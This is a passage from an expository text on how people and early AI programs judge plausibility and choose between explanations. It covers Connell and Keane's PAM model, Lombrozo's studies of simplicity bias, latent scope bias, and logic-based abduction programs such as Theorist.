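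Black, Freeman and Johnson-Laird found in 1986 that such links also affect how plausible a whole story seems. According to Louise Connell and Mark Keane's *A Model of Plausibility* (2006), the experimenters disrupted the causal order of a story's events but kept the references to people and things continuous. The harder it became to connect the events, the less plausible people found the story. This is hardly surprising, since a jumbled story soon turns into nonsense. Connell and Keane wanted to know whether plausibility also varies among stories that make perfect sense.

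### The knowledge-fitting theory

Connell and Keane (2004) asked 40 students to rate the plausibility of two-sentence stories from 0 to 10. The second sentence of each story came in four versions. After "The bottle fell off the shelf", the bottle could smash, which the fall would cause. It could be pretty, which is just an attribute of the bottle. It could sparkle, which might happen at any time, or it could melt, which has no obvious connection with falling. The students rated the causal stories highest on average, followed by the attributal, temporal and unrelated ones.

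Connell and Keane ran a second experiment to test whether the students were responding to the words rather than the events. "Strong tea" sounds better than "powerful tea", and earlier work had found that people's ratings of such phrases closely follow how often the words turn up in similar contexts. In the second experiment, pairs of stories described the same event in different words, and the choice of words had no reliable effect on the ratings.

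According to the *knowledge-fitting theory*, a scenario is plausible to the extent that it fits what a person already knows. On this theory, people first infer how the scenario's events connect, and then assess how good the connection is. A connection is good if several separate pieces of knowledge support it, it doesn't need a long and convoluted justification, and it doesn't require anything that the story left out. For example, a falling bottle could melt if it landed on a metal floor that something had made extremely hot, but that explanation is long, and the reader has to invent the hot floor.

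### How PAM scores a scenario

Connell and Keane turned the theory into a program, the Plausibility Analysis Model or PAM. Given "The pack saw the fox. The hounds growled", it works roughly like this:

1. It simplifies each sentence and puts it into a standard form. "The hounds growled" becomes growl(dog).
2. It checks the first sentence against a knowledge base, a store of facts and conditions that the researchers wrote by hand. Only an animal can see, and a pack consists of dogs, which are animals. Only something that isn't abstract can be seen, and a fox qualifies.
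3. It looks for every way in which the second sentence could be true. The dogs may be growling because they are in pain, or because they are hunting the fox, since dogs are predators and foxes are prey. Each such chain of conditions is a *path*.
4. It marks a path as hypothetical if the path needs something the story didn't mention, such as another animal for the dogs to growl at.
5. It calculates a rating from 0 to 10.

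The rating depends on the number of paths (P), the average number of conditions on a path (L) and the share of the paths that are hypothetical (H). Connell and Keane, in *PAM*, an earlier paper on the program, give the formula as

rating = 10 × [1 − (1 − 1/(L + 1)) / (P − H + 1)]².

The fraction in square brackets measures how implausible the scenario is. Longer paths increase the numerator, and additional paths increase the denominator. If PAM finds no path, the rating is 0.

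One set of test stories begins "The waitress dropped the cup".

| What the cup did | Paths | Average length | Paths with nothing invented | PAM's rating | People's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It smashed (causal) | 11 | 3.6 | 2 | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| It was delicate (attributal) | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| It glistened (temporal) | 2 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| It floated (unrelated) | 0 | – | 0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

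For the delicate cup, the top of the fraction is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 and the bottom is 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, so the rating is 10 × (1 − 0.25)², or 5.6. For the glistening cup, the top is 0.75 and the bottom is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, so the rating is 3.9. For the smashed cup, nine of the eleven paths are hypothetical, so H is 0.82. The fraction is then 0.07 and the rating is 8.6, just under the 8.7 that Connell and Keane report.

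The formula penalises invention much more when there are few paths. If no path had needed anything extra, the rating for the glistening cup, which had two paths, would have risen from 3.9 to 5.6, while the rating for the smashed cup, which had eleven, would have risen by only about a tenth of a point. That seems reasonable, since someone who can think of several ways for a dropped cup to smash has little reason to worry that some of them involve guesswork.

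### Comparing PAM with people

Connell and Keane ran PAM on 60 sentence pairs from their experiments: 22 causal, 20 attributal, 9 temporal and 9 unrelated. They compared its ratings with the average rating that people gave each pair. The correlation was 0.776 (1 would be a perfect match), so PAM's ratings accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in people's. The averages for each type of story came out in the same order:

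| Type of connection | People's average | PAM's average | PAM's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 7.8 | 8.3 | 0.5 too high |
| Attributal | 5.5 | 6.1 | 0.6 too high |
| Temporal | 4.2 | 5.5 | 1.3 too high |
| Unrelated | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 too low |

PAM reproduces this order without any rule that favours causes, because causal stories have many more paths, an average of nearly eleven compared with about two for temporal stories. The researchers wrote the knowledge base without looking at the test pairs and didn't adjust it afterwards to fit the ratings. They chose the shape of the formula partly because it matched human judgements well, but they had built the program with a different set of pairs.

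They then varied the weight of each of the three quantities. PAM still put the four types in the right order with weights from about 0.5 to 1.5 times their normal values. The correlation fell to 0.33 when path length had almost no weight, to 0.61 when the count of paths with nothing invented had almost none, and below zero when the number of paths had almost none. All three quantities therefore matter to the program's success.

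The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because a program could do quite well on these 60 pairs just by telling apart the four types, whose averages differ widely. Connell and Keane report no separate correlation for each type, so it isn't clear how well PAM ranks one causal story against another. That task is harder, and it is the one a doctor faces when either of two possible diseases would cause the symptoms.

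PAM also handles only pairs of short, grammatically simple sentences about things in its knowledge base. Its developers see no obstacle in principle to longer texts, but they accept that the program might need changes to cope with hundreds of paths. A larger knowledge base might also produce so many paths that they distort the ratings, in which case the developers suggest capping the number.

A more basic limit is that PAM rates scenarios, not explanations. When dogs growl at a fox, the path on which they are hunting and the path on which they are in pain both raise the rating. But these are rival explanations of the growling, and evidence for one is usually a reason to doubt the other. PAM's rating is therefore closer to a judgement of how expected the growling was than to a judgement of any one explanation. Two of the rating's three ingredients could still help to rank explanations. A short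 path resembles a simple explanation, and a hypothetical path has what Norton calls an evidential debt, because it relies on something for which there is no evidence yet.

The rating isn't a probability either, since the knowledge base doesn't record how often dropped cups smash. Connell (2003), in *A Cognitive Theory and Model of Plausibility*, argues that people separate the two ideas as well. Someone may find it plausible that there was once life on Mars without thinking it probable. Conversely, an explanation may be probable because people have eliminated all the others, and still seem implausible. In an unpublished study of Connell's, the clear differences between the four types of story disappeared when people rated how probable the stories were instead of how plausible. This is some evidence against equating plausibility with prior probability, at least as ordinary people use the words.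 (Friedman and Halpern's plausibility measures, which rank hypotheses without numbers, don't attempt to describe human judgement.)

### Making people look for a connection

People rated the floating cup 2, while PAM rated it 0. Some people may have imagined the waitress dropping it into a sink. In *Making the Implausible Plausible*, Connell (2004) tested what happens when people have to look for such a connection. She took the first sentences of twenty causal stories and paired them at random with second sentences from the others, producing stories such as "The teacher misspelled a word. The vase smashed."

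Thirty-six students then judged whether each story was plausible. A third answered only yes or no, and accepted 31 per cent of the stories. Another third first wrote down how long after the first event the second happened, and accepted 42 per cent. The rest first wrote down why they thought the second event happened, and accepted 65 per cent. One explanation might be that the teacher stepped back to look at the misspelled word and bumped into the vase.

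When 36 other students rated the same stories from 0 to 10, the average was 3.5 with no question beforehand and 5.2 after the question about why. Ordinary causal stories had averaged 7.8 in the earlier experiment, so the invented connections made the stories acceptable but not very plausible. Asking when the second event happened raised the average almost as much here, to 5.0.

Connell suggests that people are lazy about connecting events and do so only when a connection is obvious or someone asks for one. Students who had just written down an explanation may also have been reluctant to call the result implausible. On either account, a low rating may mean only that no connection came to mind. That is a much weaker reason to reject a hypothesis than having looked for a connection and found none. PAM can't reproduce this effect because it always searches its whole knowledge base.

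### Plausibility as story-building

In *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking*, Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023) object that sentences about falling bottles are a poor guide to how people make sense of complicated events. In their model, a surprise prompts a person to build a story that leads step by step from an earlier state of affairs to the surprising one. At each step, or *transition*, the person uses imagination to judge whether the known causes would be enough to produce the next state. If they wouldn't, the person feels the gap as mental strain.

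People can reduce the strain by looking for more information, questioning the awkward data, making an assumption or adding to the story. If the strain grows too great, they lose faith in the story and look for another. In this model, people stop asking for deeper causes once the strain eases and the story seems plausible enough. This resembles Lipton's and Musgrave's advice to accept the best explanation only if it is also good enough, though here people judge "good enough" by feeling.

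One of their examples is the crash of Air France flight 447 in June 2009, with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot switched off. The pilot at the controls then climbed steeply until the plane stalled and fell into the sea. It is hard to see why a trained pilot would do that, but two further facts explain most of it. The manufacturers had led crews to believe that the plane couldn't stall, and the pilot apparently didn't know that this protection depended on working sensors. The stall warning also stopped at very low speeds, so it went silent as the danger grew and came back on when another pilot lowered the nose to gain speed. With those facts included, each step follows fairly naturally from the one before.

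Unlike PAM, this model applies directly to a choice between rival explanations. In 1988 the captain of the American warship USS *Vincennes* had to decide whether an approaching aircraft was an airliner or a military plane about to attack. Neither story fit all of the information. Klein and colleagues say he found it harder to explain away the information that didn't fit an airliner, so he rejected that story. The ship shot down the aircraft, which was an Iranian airliner. Comparing two stories by how much each leaves unexplained is sensible, but the result is only as reliable as the information and beliefs behind it.

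The evidence for the model is thin. Klein and colleagues drew on 23 written accounts, chosen from 73 they had collected for an earlier study without fixed criteria. Gary Klein alone read each account and tried to imagine being the person who had to make sense of the events. That is a reasonable way to come up with a theory, but it can't show that people feel strain at the gaps in a story or that the strain makes them reject it. The paper suggests some tests. For example, if the model is right, people's efforts to close a gap should stop abruptly when the pieces fit together, rather than gradually.

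In Connell's thesis, people took about 2.2 seconds to judge causal stories and 1.8 seconds to judge attributal ones, although they rated the causal stories as more plausible. These timings cast doubt on the simplest version of the idea, that plausibility is just ease of imagining. If it were, people should judge the most plausible scenarios fastest. Klein could answer that a causal story takes longer because it has more steps, each of which may still be easy. Testing this would require measuring the strain at each step separately.

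### Why the knowledge stays unstated

People can often judge that something is plausible without being able to find, or even notice, the knowledge that makes it plausible. Connell describes experiments by Lynne Reder in which people read a story and later saw a test sentence. After a delay, they were quicker to say whether the sentence *could* be true, given the story, than whether it had appeared in the story. In a related experiment, people learned facts about a man called Marty doing his laundry. Learning more facts made them slower to confirm that they had seen the sentence "Marty cleaned the lint trap", but quicker to confirm that it was plausible. According to Connell, remembering requires a search for one particular fact, whereas a plausible sentence only has to connect with something the person knows, and more knowledge offers more possible connections.

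The judgement also seems to happen whether or not people want it to. Isberner and Richter, in *Can readers ignore implausibility?*, found that readers can't ignore implausible information even when noticing it makes them worse at their task. Klein and colleagues mention a similar experiment with texts such as "Frank has a broken leg. He calls the plumber." People were slower to give a positive response after an implausible word. To find anything wrong with that text, a reader needs some idea of what plumbers do and what legs are, but doesn't have to consciously recall either fact.

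Writing such knowledge down is much harder than using it. Connell and Keane had to specify in PAM that something can melt only if it is not already liquid, and can be seen only if it is not abstract. Hardly anybody would give these conditions as reasons for finding a story plausible, because they are too obvious, but the program needs them. The full list of conditions behind an ordinary judgement would be very long, and a person who tried to write it out would omit most of them.

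People may have nothing more to write down about some of this knowledge. Khemlani and colleagues point out that people who know sewing machines well can explain how the parts work together, but eventually can only say that one thing causes another, "and that's that". So the reasons people give for a judgement of plausibility probably cover only a small part of what it depends on, and may not even be the ones that led to the judgement. The students who explained how a misspelled word led to a smashed vase made up a connection because they were asked to, and most people who read the story without being asked to explain it didn't find it plausible.

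People tend not to check assumptions that nobody has stated. On 6 March 1987, the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. The master, the chief officer and the bosun had each inferred that the assistant bosun had closed them, as a crew member normally would before sailing, but he was asleep in his bunk. The sea came in through the doors soon after the ferry left the harbour, and nearly 200 people died.

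## Where people's rankings depart from probability

A researcher can show that people misjudge an explanation only if the case has a known right answer. Everyday cases seldom have one, because people bring their own knowledge to them and nobody can say exactly what their priors should be. Psychologists have therefore asked about the illnesses of imaginary aliens, where people know only what the experimenter tells them.

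### One disease or two

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, described an alien called Treda with sore "minttels" and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease always causes sore minttels but never spots, and a Humel infection always causes spots but never sore minttels. Nothing else causes either symptom. Lombrozo asked students which diagnosis was the most satisfying explanation.

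The first experiment had 48 participants. Of those who learned nothing about how common the diseases were, 96 per cent chose the single disease. That is sensible, because if each disease affects one alien in ten independently of the others, one in ten has Tritchet's syndrome but only one in a hundred has both of the other diseases. Many of the students gave a reason like this, while others said that one disease was enough to explain the symptoms, or that it was simpler.

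In the second experiment, 144 people also learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. Tritchet's syndrome always affected 50, but the numbers for the other two diseases varied between eight groups of 18 people. The table below shows the results for five of the groups. The third column assumes that Treda's illness has one of these two explanations.

| Aliens with each of the other two diseases | Odds, one disease to two | Probability of one disease | People who chose one disease |
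|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 15 to 1 | 94% | 94% |
| 195 and 214 | 9 to 10 | 47% | 89% |
| 250 and 220 | 2 to 3 | 40% | 61% |
| 268 and 280 | 1 to 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 610 and 620 | 1 to 10 | 9% | 39% |

Across all eight groups, 71 per cent chose the single disease. People responded to the figures, and Lombrozo found no clear sign that they gave them too little weight. Their choices looked like those of Bayesian reasoners who started out thinking the simpler explanation was about four times as probable as the figures implied (margin of error 2.3 to 6 times). Each person made only one choice, so this fourfold advantage describes the group, and some people may have worked out the odds correctly while others ignored the figures.

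The odds in the table come from multiplying the two diseases' frequencies, which is correct only if the diseases occur independently. Someone who suspected that Morad's disease protects against Humel infections could reasonably make some of the choices, but not those in the bottom row. In that row, 610 of 750 aliens have one disease and 620 have the other, so at least 480 must have both, nearly ten times the number with Tritchet's syndrome.

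Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the choices well either. On a separate problem that required the same kind of multiplication, 69 per cent of participants got the right answer, and they weren't significantly more likely than the rest to choose two diseases.

### Misremembering how common a cause is

In a third experiment, 108 people learned the frequencies from slides instead of reading them. For each disease, they saw 75 aliens, some of which tested positive. They then diagnosed Treda and estimated how common each disease was. Even when a pair of diseases was ten times as probable as a single disease, 41 per cent chose the single disease.

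Tritchet's syndrome (or whichever disease caused both symptoms) affected about 7 per cent of the aliens. When having two diseases was twice as probable as having the single disease, people who chose the single disease estimated its frequency at 19 per cent on average, while those who chose two diseases estimated it at 8 per cent. When having two diseases was ten times as probable, the two groups' average estimates were 29 and 10 per cent. Their estimates for the other diseases didn't differ significantly.

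Lombrozo concludes that choosing the simple explanation, a single disease, led people to overestimate how common that disease was. If the overestimates had instead led people to choose it, they should also have appeared when the odds were more even, and they didn't. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on only about 26 people who chose the single disease against the odds.

In the fourth experiment, Lombrozo removed most of the preference by giving people one more figure. With the odds at 2 to 3 against the single disease, she told one group that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases, so they could compare that number directly with the 50 who had the single disease. Only 17 per cent chose the single disease, compared with 61 per cent at the same odds in the second experiment. The preference therefore seems to depend on having to work out the probability of a combination. Another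 group didn't get the extra figure, but had to choose the most *likely* explanation instead of the most satisfying one. Since 46 per cent of them still chose the single disease, the preference isn't just a matter of how people understand "satisfying".

### Ignoring absent causes

In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo propose that the preference arises because people considering an explanation think about the causes it requires to be present and ignore those it requires to be absent.

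One of Vrantsidis and Lombrozo's examples is an antique clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs would cause both problems. Worn gears would make it run slow, and a winding malfunction would make it skip hours. "The spring-plugs are misplaced" can mean that they are misplaced whatever the state of the other parts. Following Elliott Sober, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo call this an *agnostic* explanation. It can also mean that the spring-plugs are misplaced and the other parts are fine, which is an *atheist* explanation.

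Suppose each fault occurs independently in 20 per cent of clocks and always produces its effects, so the odds depend only on how common each combination is. If we ignore absent faults, the probability of misplaced spring-plugs is 0.2 and the probability of both other faults is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the odds are 5 to 1 in favour of the single fault. If we count absent faults, the probability of the single fault alone is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128 and the probability of only the other two is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032, so the odds still favour the single fault, by 4 to 1.

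The two methods disagree if each fault occurs in 80 per cent of clocks.

| How common each fault is | Absent faults | One fault | Two faults | Odds, one to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Ignored | 0.2 | 0.04 | 5 to 1 |
| 20% | Counted | 0.128 | 0.032 | 4 to 1 |
| 80% | Ignored | 0.8 | 0.64 | 5 to 4 |
| 80% | Counted | 0.032 | 0.128 | 1 to 4 |

When faults are common, working parts are rare. Two faults are then more probable than one, because the one-fault explanation requires two working parts and the two-fault explanation requires only one.

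Vrantsidis and Lombrozo tested this in three studies with 982 people. They stated the absences outright, as in "misplaced spring-plugs (not worn gears or a winding malfunction)", so ignoring them was a mistake. In the first study, people rated the two explanations on a scale from 5 (the simple one is far more likely) to −5 (the complex one is far more likely). The average rating was 1.8 when faults were rare. When faults were common, it should have been about −1.8, but it was 1.1. Among the people whose answers could be classified, 43 per cent always favoured one fault, as someone who ignored absences would, and only 14 per cent switched correctly.

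In one version of the second study, the absences affected the result. Three machines in a factory sometimes need oil. Machine A takes four ounces, and B and C take two each. If the factory used exactly four ounces one day, either A got oil and the others didn't, or B and C did and A didn't. The absences matter here because oiling all three machines would have used eight ounces. In the comparison version, the machines used different kinds of oil, and oiling an extra machine would have left the evidence unchanged. When the absences mattered, the share of people who switched correctly rose from 16 to 34 per cent, but 52 per cent still favoured the single cause throughout.

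In the third study, some people read about machines that were on or off, and others about machines in high-power or low-power mode. The second description replaces an absence (being off) with a state that has its own effect (low-power mode). With this description, the average preference reversed almost completely when causes were common rather than rare, as it should.

That reversal is less decisive than it looks. When every machine is in one mode or the other, both explanations mention three causes, so a preference for fewer causes would favour neither. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo accept that this preference may also play a part. The oil study is better evidence for their account, because it kept the number of causes the same and changed only the relevance of the absences.

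Ignoring absent causes can't explain all of people's answers about the aliens, though. In the bottom row of the first table, the odds favour two diseases over one by 10 to 1 if we ignore absences, and by about 290 to 1 if we count them. Anyone who ignored absences should still have chosen two diseases, but 39 per cent of participants didn't.

People probably leave absences out because doing so usually makes hardly any difference to the ranking. If Alice fetches a glass of water, the obvious explanation is that she was thirsty. The complete explanation would add that she wasn't watering her plants, putting out a fire or studying how water bends light, but most of these things are rare.

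### Does simplicity count twice?

A preference for simple explanations could affect a person's reasoning through the prior, through the likelihood or separately from both. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, used the alien diseases to try to distinguish these possibilities. They asked 233 people to rate each explanation from 0 to 100, either for its probability or for how satisfying it was, and then to estimate its prior and likelihood.

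People gave the single disease a higher prior than the pair, 33 per cent against 23 on average, and a higher likelihood, 81 per cent against 66. Even after the researchers adjusted for these differences, people rated the probability of the single disease about 28 points higher than that of the pair.

A second group of 233 people received the first group's priors and likelihoods as facts about the planet. The unexplained advantage for the single disease fell to 13 points in ratings of probability, but only from about 28 points to 24 in ratings of satisfaction, a drop that could be due to chance. This suggests that people use simplicity partly as a substitute for a difficult calculation, and rely on it less when the calculation gets easier. They also seem to find simple explanations satisfying for reasons that have little to do with probability.

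The remaining 13 points resemble the bonus that some explanationists recommend giving the best explanation. They could also come from errors in combining the figures, since few people can apply Bayes' rule in their heads.

### When people prefer the more complex explanation

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, argue that people also sometimes prefer complex explanations. On this account, people assume that a simpler explanation was more probable beforehand, but that a more complex one fits the evidence better. A cold, for example, is common, but it explains a patient's sneezing better than their stomach ache. An allergy together with a stomach virus is rarer but fits both symptoms.

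Participants read about elves whose diseases "can cause" certain symptoms, without being told how often. One group judged whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have the single disease or the pair. On a scale from −5 to 5, where 0 meant no preference, they leaned towards the single disease by 2.2 points. Another group judged whether an elf with the single disease or one with the pair was more likely to develop both symptoms, and leaned towards the pair by 1.4 points.

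Probability theory doesn't require the second preference. If every disease produces each of its symptoms 80 per cent of the time, independently, then both elves have a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of developing the two symptoms. If a single disease tends to produce its symptoms together, the elf with that disease is more likely to have both. In the 2022 study, people gave the single disease the higher likelihood, the reverse of Johnson and colleagues' result. In a follow-up, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo reproduced both results and traced the difference partly to what each wording implied about whether the symptoms occur together. So people may be reasoning quite well about likelihoods from assumptions the experimenters didn't intend.

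People's preference for a single cause also depends on the subject. Johnson and colleagues compared physical cases, such as odd patterns in ultraviolet waves, with social ones, such as good teamwork in a volleyball team. People gave single causes a higher prior in the physical cases but not in the social ones, and in the social cases they thought that two causes fitted the evidence better. When other participants had to name the most likely explanation, the expectation that social events have many causes weakened their preference for a single cause, but on average they still favoured one, even for the volleyball team.

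In some other experiments, people preferred more complex explanations. In earlier work by Johnson and colleagues, people choosing a curve to fit a scatter of points picked ones that were too complicated, and believed that these came closer to the points even when they didn't. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo note that people often prefer complex explanations in studies that use more realistic ones. This may be because several causes can each make an effect more likely, as several risk factors do for a disease, or because people want an informative answer. People could prefer complex explanations for either reason without making a mistake about probability.

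People also do fairly well with a different kind of simplicity. As the earlier coin example showed, Bayes' rule penalises a hypothesis that could have fitted many different results. *Bayesian Occam's Razor Is a Razor of the People* (Blanchard, Lombrozo and Nichols, 2018) tested whether people do the same. Participants read about two equally common frog-like species, velmos and zorgits, whose young inherit their mother's number of red spots. A quarter of velmos have two spots. Participants had to say which species a mother and two babies with two spots each belonged to.

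Some participants read that zorgits always have two spots, which makes a zorgit family four times as probable as a velmo family. Others read that zorgits have anything from one to four, which makes the two families equally probable, or anything from one to a hundred, which makes a velmo family 25 times as probable. On a scale from 1 (strongly velmos) to 6 (strongly zorgits), the average answers were 4.6, 4.0 and 2.6. People moved in the right direction, but they preferred velmos at odds of 25 to 1 no more strongly than they preferred zorgits at odds of 4 to 1. Only 6 per cent mentioned anything like flexibility when explaining their choice. The penalty also appeared in a second experiment, about bags of sweets, in which the probabilities were too hard to work out.

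### Predictions nobody can check

People also tend to distrust an explanation that predicts something they can't observe, which psychologists call the *latent scope* bias. Suppose your car smells of antifreeze because of a fault in either the cooling system or the exhaust, and both faults are equally common. A cooling fault would switch on the "check engine" light and an exhaust fault wouldn't, but the bulb has burnt out. *Probabilistic Versus Heuristic Accounts of Explanation in Children* (Johnston, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) reports that adults in such cases prefer the exhaust explanation, as a 2011 study by Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer found.

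The dead bulb gives no reason to prefer either fault. A working bulb would be equally likely to light up, which would show that the cooling system was at fault, or stay dark, which would show that the exhaust was. Without a working bulb, each fault still has a probability of 0.5.

Johnston and colleagues think people guess whether the unseen effect is present. Engine lights are usually off, so people guess that this one would be off too, and count the guess as evidence against a cooling system fault. The mistake is to consider how often the light comes on in cars generally, instead of in cars with one of these two faults. When the unseen effect is common, people make the opposite mistake and favour the explanation that predicts it.

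Johnston and colleagues found the same bias in children aged four and five. They showed 31 children a toy with a fan and a light. One colour of coin made only the fan turn, and another also turned on the light. The experimenter practised with the children until they understood that the light could be on even when a cover hid it. She then covered the light, drew a coin unseen from a bag with five of each colour, and put it in the toy, and the fan turned. When asked which coin had gone in, 24 of the 31 children chose the one that worked only the fan. But the children could overcome the bias when the bag held eight coins that worked both the fan and the light and only two that worked just the fan.

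In ordinary life the bias may do less harm. If a cooling fault would have produced a warning light, a puddle and a loud noise, and the driver mentions none of them, that is some evidence against a cooling fault, unless we know that the driver had no way of noticing them.

### Imagining an explanation makes it more credible

Explaining something can also make people more confident that it is true. Lombrozo cites experiments from the early 1990s in which D. J. Koehler found that people who thought of possible explanations for an event or fact could come to judge it more probable. People who had to explain how a misspelled word led to a smashed vase found the story more plausible afterwards.

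An explanation that someone else supplies can have the same effect. In a study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the United States breaking off relations with the Soviet Union than to the United States breaking off relations at all. The first cannot be more probable, since it includes the second. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, and a break with an obvious reason is easier to believe. Such effects can matter in court, since jurors' decisions in other experiments varied with whether witnesses appeared in the order of the story or in a random order.

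Some increase in confidence is reasonable. A person who couldn't see why the two countries would break off relations, and then thinks of a way it could happen, has learned that a break is less far-fetched than it seemed. But they should then raise the probability of a break for any reason by at least as much. They should also remember that they might have found an equally good story about the two countries maintaining relations.

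### Credibility comes first

How credible people already find a hypothesis also affects how well they think it explains something. *Determinants of Judgments of Explanatory Power* (Colombo, Bucher and Sprenger, 2017) describes five online experiments in which people read short reports of made-up studies. Some reports had credible hypotheses, such as a link between anabolic steroids and physical strength, and others had implausible ones, such as a link between eating pizza and immunity to flu. People then said how far they agreed that the hypothesis explained the results.

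Credibility strongly affected the ratings and also affected which other features mattered. When the hypothesis was credible, people responded to how widely the results seemed to apply, which the researchers varied through sample size, and to how strongly the two things were associated (*statistical relevance*). They didn't respond to whether the report used causal language such as "leads to" or only said "is associated with".

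The participants had a good reason to take plausibility into account. Someone who doubts that pizza prevents flu will suspect that luck or a badly run study produced the result, and in that case the pizza doesn't explain it. Taking plausibility into account looks like a confusion only on a measure of explanatory power such as Schupbach and Sprenger's, which is designed to leave out how plausible a hypothesis is.

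In their earlier work, Colombo and colleagues gave participants the prior probabilities as numerical frequencies, and these had no effect on judgements of explanation. People seem to draw on their world model for plausibility much more readily than on a number they are given.

### Errors or sensible defaults?

Some of these judgements are plainly errors. The aliens in the bottom row of the table are far more likely to have two diseases than one, and the dead bulb can't count against the cooling system. It is harder to say whether the habits behind the errors are bad.

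Johnson and colleagues argue that these rules of thumb mostly serve people well. No doctor knows the joint probability of every combination of diseases and symptoms, and there may be no usable figures for a political forecast or a puzzle about a friend's behaviour. In such cases a rule of thumb is the best anyone can do, and "one cause is more likely than two" is usually right because most causes are rare.

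The fourfold advantage for simple explanations may also cause fewer errors than it seems to. Someone who multiplied the odds of the simpler explanation by four, and otherwise followed Bayes' rule, would choose wrongly only when the complex explanation was between one and four times as probable as the simpler one. People also rely on this preference less when they have better information, as they did when Lombrozo told them how many aliens had both diseases.

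Background knowledge about frequencies probably isn't what kept people from switching. Their choices would be easier to defend if they treated an imaginary planet like the real world, where faults and diseases are mostly rare. But when Vrantsidis and Lombrozo asked people how common they thought such causes really were, the answers varied widely and didn't predict people's preferences.

The experiment on memory is the best evidence that preferring simple explanations can do harm. The preference is fairly safe as a default if evidence can correct it, but people who chose the simple explanation when it was less probable also remembered its cause as more common than it was. If that happens outside the laboratory, a doctor who prefers single diagnoses could remember more such cases than they had seen, which would make the preference look justified.

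The preference for a single cause is also least reliable where causes are common. In a poor region, bad schools and unaffordable housing may each affect most people, so a person whose poverty has only one of these causes is unusual. Similarly, a patient could easily have two common diseases, and a doctor who finds one that accounts for all the symptoms may stop looking and leave the other untreated.

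## Programs that search for the best explanation

A programmer who wants a computer to diagnose illness has to decide in advance what makes one diagnosis better than another, including whether one rare disease is a better diagnosis than two common ones. Since the 1970s, researchers in artificial intelligence have tried several designs for programs that look for particular explanations and choose between them. These programs differ from PAM, the program that rated two-sentence stories, which scored whole scenarios.

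| Design | What people supply | What the program looks for | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-based abduction | Rules, constraints and a list of permitted assumptions | Assumptions that, with the rules, entail the observation | One or more explanations, often unranked |
| Set covering | A list of which disorders can cause which symptoms, sometimes with probabilities | Sets of disorders that account for every symptom | The smallest or likeliest sets |
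| Weighted abduction | Rules with weights, and a price for each assumption | Proofs of what a text states | The cheapest proof and its assumptions |
| Bayesian network | Causes and effects, with probabilities | Combinations of causes that fit the evidence | The most probable combination |
| Explanatory coherence | Statements about what explains or contradicts what | A stable balance between supporting and competing claims | Accepted and rejected claims |

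### Assumptions that entail the evidence

The first design uses only logic. Suppose someone finds the grass wet in the morning. A programmer has written two rules: the grass is wet if it rained, and the grass is wet if the sprinkler was on. The programmer has also listed what the program may assume without proof, which here is "it rained" and "the sprinkler was on". An explanation of an observation O is then a set E of these assumptions that meets two conditions:

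- The rules and E together entail O.
- E doesn't contradict the rules or break any constraint.

In the version called *abductive logic programming*, the constraints rule out certain combinations. *The CIFF Proof Procedure for Abductive Logic Programming with Constraints* (2009) describes them as restricting the range of possible explanations. For example, rain and the sprinkler each explain the wet grass. But if the programmer adds the fact that the sun was shining and a constraint that it never rains while the sun shines, only the sprinkler is left.

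Poole (1989), in *Explanation and Prediction*, describes how a program named Theorist finds explanations:

1. It tries to prove the observation from the facts, using any permitted assumptions it needs, and records which ones the proof used.
2. It takes those assumptions one at a time and tries to prove each false from the facts and the assumptions before it.
3. If all these attempts fail, the assumptions are an explanation.

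Theorist therefore accepts any assumption that its facts don't exclude. If the programmer forgets a constraint, the program will produce explanations that no sensible person would consider.

The direction of the rules matters too. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causal reasoning, argued that programs must distinguish rules about causes from rules about evidence. In his example, a program has one rule from cause to effect, "if it rained, the grass is wet", and one from evidence to cause, "if the grass is wet, the sprinkler was on". By combining them, the program could conclude from last night's rain that the sprinkler was on. Poole avoids this problem by writing rules only from cause to effect and letting the program search backwards. If the user reports that the grass is cold and shiny, Theorist finds both explanations, rain and the sprinkler. It also predicts that the user's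 shoes are wet, because both explanations imply it.

Theorist has no probabilities for comparing two explanations, so it needs another way to choose between them. Poole suggests several, including preferring the explanation that assumes less. For example, a broken leg explains a sore leg, and so does a broken tibia (the shin bone), because a broken tibia is a broken leg. The program should assume only the broken leg, since there is no evidence that the tibia in particular is broken.

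This is safe advice, but it can favour dull explanations. Suppose a library user borrows logic books and writes computer programs. The explanation that assumes the least is that this person is interested in logic and in computer science. An interest in the formal side of artificial intelligence would account for both, and Poole admits that one could call this the better explanation because it is simpler and more fundamental. In the case of Jones's lung cancer, too, the more informative explanation was the riskier one.

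Poole rejects ranking explanations by their number of assumptions, because a slight change in how the programmer describes the problem can change that number. He adds that it isn't reasonable always to prefer one rare disease to two common ones. In *Towards solving the multiple extension problem*, Neufeld and Poole (1987) point out that people sometimes choose between explanations by inferring something implicit in how a problem is stated. A program can't do that unless somebody has made the implicit part explicit. They propose combining the rules with probabilities.

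*Improving Adherence to Heart Failure Management Guidelines via Abductive Reasoning* (2017) describes another problem, caused by irrelevant assumptions. Some programs decide whether every permitted assumption is true or false, even those unrelated to the observation. If "the cat is asleep" were on the list, such a program would give two explanations for the wet grass: rain with the cat asleep, and rain with the cat awake. Each irrelevant assumption doubles the number of answers. The paper's method starts from the observation and explores only the knowledge relevant to it.

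### One rare disorder or two common ones

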